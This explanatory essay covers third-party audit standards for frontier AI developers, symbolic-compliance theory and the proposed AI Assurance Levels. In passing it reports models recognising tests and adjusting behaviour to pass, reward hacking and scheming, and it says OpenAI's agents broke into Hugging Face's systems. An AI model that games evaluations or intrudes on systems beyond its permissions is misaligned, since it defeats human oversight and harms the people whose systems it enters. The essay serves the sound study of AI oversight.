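# Third-party audit standards for frontier AI: how auditors and developers use them, and whether they become symbolic compliance

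## What a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer is

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer, an outside body examines whether the company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its systems and practices meet stated criteria. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders have few ways to check what these companies report about their models, because some of the relevant details would help an attacker, some are trade secrets, and many take an expert to interpret. Other industries with the same difficulty rely on auditors, who examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion the public can use.

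Third-party auditing of frontier AI developers is new. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* as a pilot of informal procedures for testing models before release. By October 2026, Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Whether such arrangements change what developers do or mainly make them look responsible depends a good deal on who makes which decisions.

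### Evaluation, audit, assurance and certification

People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) offer the most careful definitions in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, such as giving a model a set of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's report of how much computing power it used for a training run. In an audit, which may involve both, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims in order to tell others whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets the applicable standards. For frontier AI, the definition also requires deep access to non-public information,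 so a test that uses only a public chatbot is an evaluation but not an audit.

An audit produces assurance, which is justified confidence among people who cannot check for themselves. Assurance comes in degrees: financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for AI, the AI Assurance Levels. Certification is narrower. A certifier attests that an organisation meets a standard, and the organisation can show the certificate to customers. Accreditation is confirmation that the certifier is fit to certify. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, and a separate body to audit the auditors, because the field has no mature version of either.

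Two sets of rules govern any audit, and discussions of "audit standards" often fail to distinguish them. The criteria are what the developer has to meet. They may come from a law, a published standard or the developer's own safety framework, which sets out the capabilities the company regards as dangerous and what it will do about them. The standard for auditors covers the auditor's conduct, including independence, access, time and publication. Financial auditing has the same division, with accounting rules governing how a firm states its profit and auditing standards governing how thoroughly the auditor checks it. An audit can fail because the framework is undemanding, in which case even a scrupulous auditor will correctly report that the company complies, or because the auditor has only a week and no documents with which to apply a demanding one.

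Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and also set conditions for the people who examine them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence first among the things an evaluator needs, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the remaining items as sufficient access and freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on scoping, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions. But OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a developer for a period, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

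### Who does the work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI systems can do on their own, reviews developers' risk assessments and investigates incidents. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for studying how AI agents behave and examines the tests developers use. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, assesses whether models could help someone make biological weapons.

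Consulting firms have entered the field more recently. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, evaluates Anthropic's models, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for a range of clients. Accounting firms are relevant mainly as a precedent, since Brundage and colleagues find the richest set of analogies in financial auditing, including the Enron case. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, publishes accounts of its members' safety practices.

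The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the head of the nonprofit Fathom estimates that it has a few dozen organisations globally. People with the necessary skills have often worked at or alongside the companies being audited. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the company's tools to other firms. Disclosure and recusal can deal with a conflict of interest that comes from a friendship, but Accenture would still have a business reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic after disclosing the relationship.

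### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions that outside assessors can perform for a developer.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. The assessor may re-run the developer's tests, review their design, or trace the reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. A reviewer might ask whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Each method can miss problems. Reviewing a test's design won't reveal errors in how the company ran it, and safety documentation describes how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work under stress.

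Robustness means testing the same safety claims by other methods. Assessors use their own test suites or try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and the most dangerous attack may become known only after release.

Supplementation means adding expertise or staff to the developer's own team, as when biosecurity specialists design a test that the company lacks the knowledge to write. The Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims than about providing tailored help. Such help is useful but differs considerably from an audit, yet a company can announce all of this work as independent assessment. Goodfire, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's November 2026 programme, will analyse models during training, primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI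 safety agreement with four firms*.

The Forum's industry account describes what member companies do or have considered, without prescribing any of it. It leaves the timing and depth of outside assessment to the developer.

### The stages of an audit, and who decides at each

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares nine audit regimes in high-risk industries and divides an audit into three steps: developing the methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging the evidence and writing the report. It leaves out what happens afterwards. For frontier AI, the list also needs to cover how the auditor gets the job and what happens to the findings, because much of the dispute is about these. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, gives the terms of a six-week assessment due to begin in early December 2026.

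An audit starts with a choice of criteria. If a binding rule exists, a legislature or standards body sets them. Otherwise they usually come from the developer's own framework. The Transluce pilot will assess how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The pilot has no published pass mark, so Transluce will have to rely largely on its own view of what a good test looks like. Brundage and colleagues favour giving auditors that freedom, since the alternative is validating methods the company has already picked.

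At present, the developer hires the auditor. Stein and colleagues warn that auditors chosen by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again. Payment strengthens that incentive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, which pays Accenture, conceded when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI also reviews and approves each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Working unpaid removes only part of an auditor's dependence on the developer. METR takes no payment from AI companies either, but it has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products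 give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

The auditor and developer negotiate scope and access, and the developer has more bargaining power because it can decline. Transluce obtained access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with their raw chains of thought (the working text a model produces before its answer), many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and a selection of internal tests. Transluce may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Scope also includes time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

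Which model an auditor can examine matters as much as the number of days they have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release cannot catch problems that arise earlier, while the company is still training the model or using it internally. Many risks also lie in the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Even a skilled auditor won't find these risks if the contract covers only the finished model.

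The auditor has most of the control over how evidence is gathered, within the limits of the contract. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Much of this evidence is the company's own testimony, so it matters who may speak, and to whom. Boise State Public Radio reported that Apollo Research's assessors at OpenAI must bring the company in before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that employees are the people who tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

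The auditor makes the judgement, and Transluce has editorial control over its report, but the evidence may support only limited conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to tell from test results how a model will behave outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to pass.

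Developers and auditors also share control over redaction and publication. OpenAI will receive Transluce's report in advance and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models, though it can disclose that restrictions affected its conclusions. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's control varies by auditor. It cannot veto METR's publications, but SecureBio, whose work for the company is narrower, needs its approval. Under any such scheme, the facts a company regards as trade secrets can be the same facts a reader needs to judge the risk, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

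The developer alone decides whether to act on the findings. It may fix the fault, delay a release or change nothing, and the terms that Transluce has published don't require OpenAI to change anything. Developers do sometimes act. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American institutes found before release and that the developers then addressed. Regulators, insurers and customers could also press a developer to act, but they would have to rely mostly on the findings that aren't redacted.

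### Why developers agree to audits

An audit can find a fault before it causes an expensive incident, which gives a developer reason to want one even without outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues add several commercial motives. Business customers and government agencies may trust an audited product more readily, a record of independent review may serve as evidence in court, and investors and insurers want information about risks that they cannot otherwise price. Some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage says he expects insurers and large corporate customers to demand audits even without a legal mandate. His institute's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if he is right.

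In the autumn of 2026, developers themselves gave more political reasons for audits. Anthropic wrote that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. OpenAI cited its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it announced its programme after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, instead wants laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. He told NPR that changing the balance of power between companies and evaluators would take such laws.

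The same audit can serve both safety and reputation. Engineers can use its findings, and the company benefits from being seen to have had an outsider look. That reputational benefit exists even when the findings are thin, since few customers or journalists can tell a deep examination from a shallow one. It can also come before the findings. OpenAI publicised its assessors in mid-November, some weeks before Transluce was due to start, and Anthropic named Faculty as an evaluator while the two were still working out what Faculty could see and report. Neither sequence shows bad faith, and early disclosure of the terms allowed critics such as Von Arx to attack them. The mixture of purposes also has a precedent. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that parts of today's evaluation practice grew out of efforts to market new models.

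No frontier AI audit regime has run long enough for anyone to measure its effect on harm. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues held that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not exist, and the deeper arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI date from the last months of 2026. Participation has also been largely voluntary, so a good safety record among audited companies might reflect which companies volunteer rather than the effect of the audits. Developers have repaired faults after outside testing, and these repairs are evidence of changed conduct in particular cases, which is much easier to observe than a prevented accident.

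## Why a standard can be adopted without changing practice

A developer can improve its reputation through an audit that finds little and changes nothing. Sociologists have tried to explain this since the 1970s, mostly by studying schools, hospitals and large corporations. They use the term decoupling for cases where an organisation formally commits to one thing but continues to do or achieve another. Other scholars argue that formal commitments usually give outsiders accurate information, or that empty commitments can lead to real changes over time. The theories differ on what a company will do after an audit, so actual audits can provide evidence for or against them.

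### Formal structure as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes) from its daily work. They argued that organisations adopt formal structure partly because laws, professions and public opinion make it seem like something any proper organisation has, and not only to coordinate work, as earlier theorists had assumed. They called such beliefs myths because people take them for granted whether or not the structure works. A No Smoking sign helps protect a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Economic forecasts that no one reads can reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can cite the forecasts to show they were prudent.

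An organisation that adopts the structure outsiders expect gains legitimacy, which brings money and protection from challenge. But following general rules to the letter can get in the way of specific work, and different outsiders may demand incompatible things. An organisation that refuses the rules loses support, and one that openly admits they don't fit its work undermines their value. The stable solution is to keep the structure but let the work proceed separately from it. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and collect little data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals make treating patients their goal rather than curing them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

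Inspection threatens this solution because it may expose the gap, so Meyer and Rowan predict that such organisations will minimise inspection or turn it into a ceremony. They expect accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies to cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because that is more stable and certain than relying on inspection and control. On this theory, hiring an outside auditor does not by itself close the gap, since the auditor may become part of the ceremony.

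The prediction applies more to some organisations than to others. If a company makes its product by well-understood methods and buyers can judge the result, its success depends largely on efficiency. Ceremony matters more where methods are uncertain and results are hard to appraise. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect and even legally discredit, with high school graduates, whose education is much harder to discredit. A frontier developer resembles both, because its customers can see whether a model writes working code but can hardly tell whether it would help an attacker or deceive its operators. On this theory, we would expect developers to control coding performance closely, while their safety controls risk becoming ceremonial. Better tests could reduce that risk, since Meyer and Rowan hold that an organisation's position between these extremes can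 change.

Meyer and Rowan don't accuse decoupled organisations of fraud. Employees who profess confidence in a structure often work hard, informally, to make things work out. Meyer and Rowan also take no position on whether society is worse off overall. Their paper is a theoretical argument and lists studies that could test it.

### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not carry out

To measure decoupling, a researcher needs a policy whose execution an outsider can count. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) used share buybacks. In a buyback plan, the board authorises the company to repurchase a stated number of its own shares. The plan doesn't say exactly when, and the company may end up buying none. In the late 1980s investors were pressing American companies to show that managers served shareholders, and a buyback returns cash to shareholders that managers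 could otherwise spend on acquisitions or perks.

Westphal and Zajac studied 412 large and medium-sized companies from 1985 to 1991. The companies adopted 544 share buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. On average, in each year that a plan was open, the company bought 9 percent of the shares still available under it.

Westphal and Zajac then examined which companies bought back the least stock. Their index of the chief executive's power over the board combined how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their buyback plans. So did companies that shared directors with others that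 had not carried out their own. In earlier research, Westphal and Zajac had found that 54 percent of long-term incentive plans for chief executives never led to a grant of shares. Companies with direct board ties to firms that had neglected those plans also bought back less stock. These ties mattered more where the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac concluded that leaders learn from their contacts that they can adopt a policy symbolically, and do so when it suits them.

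The individual effects are small. A one-point rise in the index of the chief executive's power, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in yearly execution of buyback plans. Execution was about two points lower when a company had direct ties to companies that had bought nothing than when those companies had bought everything they announced. The models controlled for cash flow, debt, company size and stock returns, among other things, but the data don't show what boards intended. A plan leaves the timing open, so a board could announce a buyback in good faith and then decide to wait. Such delays are a weaker explanation for why execution varied with the chief executive's power.

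Investors can reward companies for empty announcements. Westphal and Zajac cite their own earlier finding that share prices rose after companies adopted incentive plans, including plans they then left unused. They add that even a sceptical investor has to consider how the rest of the market will react. Similarly, a customer might accept a superficial AI audit if insurers and other customers seem to accept it.

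Whether a standard changes practice may also depend on when an organisation adopts it. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) studied more than 2,700 American hospitals and their use of total quality management, a programme for continually improving how an organisation works. Early adopters adapted the programme to their own needs and gained efficiency, while later adopters used the standard form and gained legitimacy. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, the first developers to invite auditors will be a poor guide to how audits work at developers that invite them once customers or legislators expect it.

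### Gaps that nobody planned, and rules nobody expected to work

A gap between policy and practice can arise without bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Managers tended to do so deliberately when outsiders knew much less than the company did. The gap tended to emerge without anyone planning it when stakeholders wanted conflicting things.

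The remedy depends on the cause. Wider access for auditors should help against deliberate concealment, because it reduces the company's information advantage. It will help less when a developer's staff are trying to meet conflicting requirements from a regulator, a large customer and an internal release schedule. That company needs clearer priorities, and an auditor who reports only that staff broke the policy will have missed the cause.

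*Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only ceremonially, and that organisations understand this. Most of the literature assumes instead that rule-makers want their rules followed. If the paper is right, an unenforced audit requirement may be working as policymakers intended. Evidence for this would come from how the rule-maker behaves, for example if a regulator collects audit reports but never questions any of them.

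### Carrying out the policy and missing the goal

An organisation can also carry out a policy fully and still not achieve the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means-ends decoupling. They distinguish it from policy-practice decoupling, in which the organisation doesn't carry out the policy. They argue that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to align practice with policy, and that scholars preoccupied with policy-practice decoupling have overlooked the more common and more consequential problem of means-ends decoupling.

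A developer might promise to test every new model on its knowledge of pathogens, and keep the promise. If the test covers only textbook microbiology, it does not make the public safer, and stricter compliance will not help.

Bromley and Powell expect that when organisations monitor activities whose connection to the goal is unclear, their internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources move away from core goals. An AI company with this problem might keep enlarging its evaluation and documentation teams and revising its framework without getting better at preventing harm. But a company that is learning also revises its procedures, so frequent reform is weak evidence of the problem unless someone measures results.

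Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, applies the idea to voluntary sustainability standards. He calls a field opaque when practices, causes and performance are hard to understand and chart, and argues that means-ends decoupling is most common in such fields. Detailed, uniform rules are the obvious remedy for policy-practice decoupling because they are easier to enforce, but they can make means-ends decoupling worse by leaving an organisation less room to adapt to local conditions that the rule-maker didn't foresee. AI safety is opaque in much the same way. A fixed list of tests would make it easier to catch a developer that skipped one, but it would also commit auditors to tests that may no longer be adequate for a new model.

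*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, draws mainly on Britain to examine how auditing shapes the organisations being audited. Auditors cannot watch all the work, so they rely heavily on the organisation's own procedures, records and approvals. Organisations that expect an audit set up these controls to make themselves auditable. A complete set of records can then satisfy the auditor even when nobody knows whether the underlying work is good.

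Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. Managers may give the audit to a specialised department and shield everyone else from it, which is decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. Or auditing may change the work itself, so that professionals concentrate on whatever leaves a record, which Power calls colonisation. Colonisation changes practice a great deal, possibly for the worse, so a change in behaviour after an audit doesn't prove that the audit was useful.

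Power's argument applies best where auditors can't examine performance and examine systems of control instead. AI auditors can test a model directly, so they don't have to rely entirely on paperwork. They rely on it more when they assess whether a company monitors internal use or follows its own release approval procedure, because much of the evidence is documents the company wrote.

### When companies supply the meaning of the law

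Passing a law may not stop companies from setting their own criteria. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies can influence the content of a law even after it has passed, a process she called legal endogeneity. The main example is American antidiscrimination law, which prohibits discrimination but leaves open what an employer must do to comply. Personnel specialists and lawyers fill the gap with grievance procedures, evaluation systems and antiharassment policies. Other employers copy these structures, which come to look like compliance, and judges eventually treat them as evidence of it, so courts end up judging companies partly by a standard that companies devised.

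Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the last step in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the presence of such structures, especially when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory required a ruling on features of the organisation that the court couldn't observe. The opinions show how judges reasoned but not how many of the employers had discriminated, and a judge who credits a grievance procedure that works has made no mistake.

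Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Drawing on interviews with people who handle privacy at technology companies, he argued that privacy offices, impact assessments, training and paper trails were coming to replace actual protection of users. Much of the work fell to compliance professionals and outside vendors, who had reason to interpret the law's requirements as a matter of avoiding liability. Waldman's evidence shows how this can happen inside companies, but not how often it does.

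Frontier AI meets several of Edelman's conditions. Terms such as "adequate safeguards" are ambiguous, companies hold the relevant facts, and developers wrote their safety frameworks before most legislators took an interest. If a court treats an outside audit against such a framework as proof of reasonable care, the developer will have supplied both the rule and much of the evidence. The theory would be less convincing if courts or regulators regularly investigated a company's practices despite a clean audit report, or rejected a framework as too weak even though the company had followed it.

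### Why adoption may still mean something

Economists have a simpler explanation for why outsiders trust certificates. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers cannot observe a worker's ability directly, but they can observe education. If education costs able workers less effort than others, it can reveal ability even when it teaches nothing useful. The same reasoning applies to an audit. Let B be the benefit of a clean report, c₁ the cost of earning one for a developer with sound safeguards, and c₂ the cost for a developer with poor ones. The report separates the two when

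c₁ < B < c₂

because only the sound developer finds it worth having. A lenient auditor lowers c₂, since the poor developer no longer has to repair anything in order to pass. Once c₂ falls below B, both developers get a clean report and it tells the customer nothing.

Financial economists interpreted buybacks similarly. Westphal and Zajac recount their view that a company planning to buy its own shares shows confidence in its prospects, or shows that its managers won't waste spare cash. But the announcement is weak evidence of either if the company doesn't have to buy anything. The theories differ less over whether symbols can carry information than over whether a particular symbol is hard to fake.

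If passing an audit signals good safeguards, companies with poor safeguards should avoid the audit or fail it, and those that pass should already have been safer than the rest. If the audit is only ceremonial, companies with good and poor safeguards should pass at much the same rate. Even a perfect signal may leave practice unchanged, because it can help a customer choose the safer developer without making either developer safer. But a company that hopes for a clean report may improve its safeguards before it applies.

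Some organisational researchers accept that policies often begin as ceremony but argue that they need not remain so. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting system largely for show. Officials continued to allocate money at their own discretion. But the agency had to recruit people who could operate the system, and some of them believed in it. As their numbers and influence grew, the agency began to use the system in earnest. For AI, this suggests watching whom a developer hires to deal with auditors, and whether those people later gain any say over releases.

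*The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett's ethnography of an urban elementary school in the United States, describes a more painful case of recoupling, the closing of a gap between policy and practice. Teachers there had long worked with considerable freedom despite official accountability policies. When a new principal began to enforce the policies, the gap narrowed, but the teachers lost routines that had given their work meaning, and the school went through distress and open conflict. The case shows that recoupling can do damage even when practice really changes. Each of these two studies follows a single organisation closely, so they are good evidence that recoupling occurs but tell us little about how common it is.

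*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, argues that a company that announces an ambition beyond its present conduct may be describing what it wants to become. The announcement gives employees and critics something to cite, and the embarrassment of falling short can push the company to improve. A rule against promising more than one already does would discourage ambition as well as hypocrisy. The argument is conceptual, and it depends on someone inside or outside the company being able to see the gap between promise and conduct and press the company to close it.

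These more hopeful theories need a time limit, because otherwise their supporters can explain any persistent gap by saying that practice has not caught up yet. Repeated audits provide one. If the second audit finds that the company has fixed the faults identified in the first, the earlier commitment was at least partly sincere. If the same faults return, or the company rewrites the promise to match what it was already doing, symbolic compliance becomes the better explanation. However, a company may abandon a sincere promise that proves unexpectedly expensive, so it also matters whether the company gives reasons for the change and accepts some other restraint in its place.

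### Audit washing and the evidence from AI

Critics of AI audits use the term "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for an audit that makes a company or system look more accountable than the examination justifies. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu developed the idea in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They warned that audits without clear standards could give false assurance, and called for rules on who conducts an audit, what it covers and how the auditor reports it. The paper is a policy argument that describes how audits can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

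*Safetywashing* (Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many language models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. On many of the benchmarks, the more capable models also scored as safer, so a developer could report progress on safety when it had mainly built a more capable model. This is statistical evidence for a possible gap between means and ends, but it concerns the tests, and we can infer little from it about how companies respond to auditors.

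Applying Westphal and Zajac's approach to frontier audits would require a list of the changes auditors requested and a dated record of what developers then did. Much of that information is confidential. Until researchers can obtain it for many companies, the best evidence comes from individual cases and older audit regimes in other industries.

### Six questions for each case

The theories suggest six questions about any audit.

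1. Could the audit have failed the firm? This tests signalling against ceremony, because a report that every company can obtain separates nobody. It also bears on legal endogeneity: a company that writes its own criteria can make failure unlikely without any dishonesty by the auditor. The best evidence is an actual adverse finding. A published threshold for failure is weaker evidence, but still better than none.

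2. What could the auditor see? Meyer and Rowan expect inspectors to accept much at face value, and Power expects them to examine records in place of the work. Crilly and colleagues' interviews suggest that deliberate decoupling thrives on outsiders' ignorance. An auditor with raw data, working systems and employees who can speak freely is harder to satisfy with a ceremony.

3. Who chose and paid the auditor? Westphal and Zajac found that companies carried out less of their policy when the chief executive had more power over the directors meant to supervise management. Under the auditee-pays arrangement, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, the company may hold similar power over its examiner. Researchers tested a different arrangement directly in a randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat.

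4. Who controlled publication? Aspirational talk works only if critics can compare the promise with the findings, and a signal is useful only if its audience can tell a clean report from a censored one. If the company decides what appears, silence about a fault has no clear meaning.

5. Did practice change after a finding? This tests policy-practice decoupling most directly, as well as the theory that ceremonial policies become real over time. A new committee or a revised document is weak evidence. A delayed release, a repaired safeguard or a restriction on internal use is stronger, particularly if the company had not already planned it.

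6. Did outcomes improve? A company may follow every recommendation and still suffer from means-ends decoupling or from what Power calls colonisation. The relevant outcome is the harm the audit was meant to reduce, such as pollution, discrimination or misuse of a model, measured against what would probably have happened without the audit.

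## The proposed AI Assurance Levels and the limits of measurement

An audit report is of little use to people who don't know how much the auditor could see. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels, a scale from AAL-1 to AAL-4 for stating this. Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, published the proposal as he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for independent audits of frontier AI. The Decoder reported that AVERI had by then raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce also co-wrote the paper, so some of the likely auditors helped to write the scale by which outsiders would judge audits. They know the practical obstacles well, but their organisations could benefit from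 more demand for audits.

### Four levels of confidence

An assurance level indicates how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The table gives the main features of each level as Brundage and colleagues describe them. "Gray-box" means partial access to a model's internal workings, and "white-box" means full access.

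| Level | Scope and duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Deception the audit should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system; a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off; chains of thought; an overview of safeguards | Most of what the company says about itself | None that is intentional |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice; months at least | Gray-box access; samples of logs; incident and decision records; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Selective reporting of good results, but not sustained concealment |
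| AAL-3, high | The whole company; several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company and its hardware; continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspection; unannounced visits; several independent teams | Well-studied cryptography, and the absence of wholly unknown ways to cheat | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources, including small hidden training runs |

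An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding goes out of date quickly and covers little beyond the system tested. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this kind of assessment an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by re-running a sample of the company's own tests and checking that the audited model is the one in use. These checks can expose carelessness, but they cannot rule out a training run missing from the company's records.

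AAL-3 would satisfy most outsiders, but a very sceptical one might still refuse to rely on it where the stakes are highest, because the company could have tampered with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 draws on arms control, where inspectors account for possible cheating by the other side. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

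The wider scope of the higher levels guards against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor's correct finding about one part of a company doesn't hold for the whole. A developer runs many models at once, and its public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research version has much broader permissions. A new tool or a relaxed filter can make last month's result obsolete. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A secure public interface is of little use if thieves can copy the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from a poorly protected server.

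### Why the recommendations stop at AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-1 corresponds to the best existing practice, so companies can adopt it now. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. The leading developers should accept the higher cost because the greatest dangers are likely to appear first in their systems, and a mistaken audit conclusion about those systems would do the most harm.

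Most assessments fall short even of AAL-1. In the paper's survey of the field as of December 2025, most assessors had the same access as any member of the public. They usually examined a model once, although companies often update their systems without letting outsiders examine them again. They rarely studied safety culture or the controls around the model. Company reports often omitted the methods and sometimes the assessor's name, and neither companies nor assessors usually published a substantive account of the threats under examination.

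AAL-3 and AAL-4 are harder to achieve because they require confidence that nothing important is missing. An employee could switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. One partial remedy is compute accounting, in which auditors compare a company's total use of computing power with the work it has declared, but this is technically difficult. Auditors would also have to monitor the company constantly without exposing its secrets. Cryptographic methods may eventually let a company prove facts about a model without revealing the model, but the mutually confidential evaluations that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have helped to test have so far covered only small systems not in commercial use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment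 began soon.

### Who audits the auditors

A scale like this gives auditors an incentive to claim a higher level than their work deserves. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress established after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, and its methods would include having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could also fine auditors or withdraw their credentials. A government would give final approval to its standards, but because the body would be private, it could pay more than a government agency and compete for scarce experts.

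Such a body could fall under the influence of those it supervises. The paper therefore proposes that it have varied funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and that several governments help appoint and remove board members. Until a law creates the body, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay independent watchdogs to publish assessments of audit quality at least quarterly.

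Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards within each audit. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company, and standard contracts should make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors should record their questions and measures of success before they see results. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors may. Payment arrangements should also change, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

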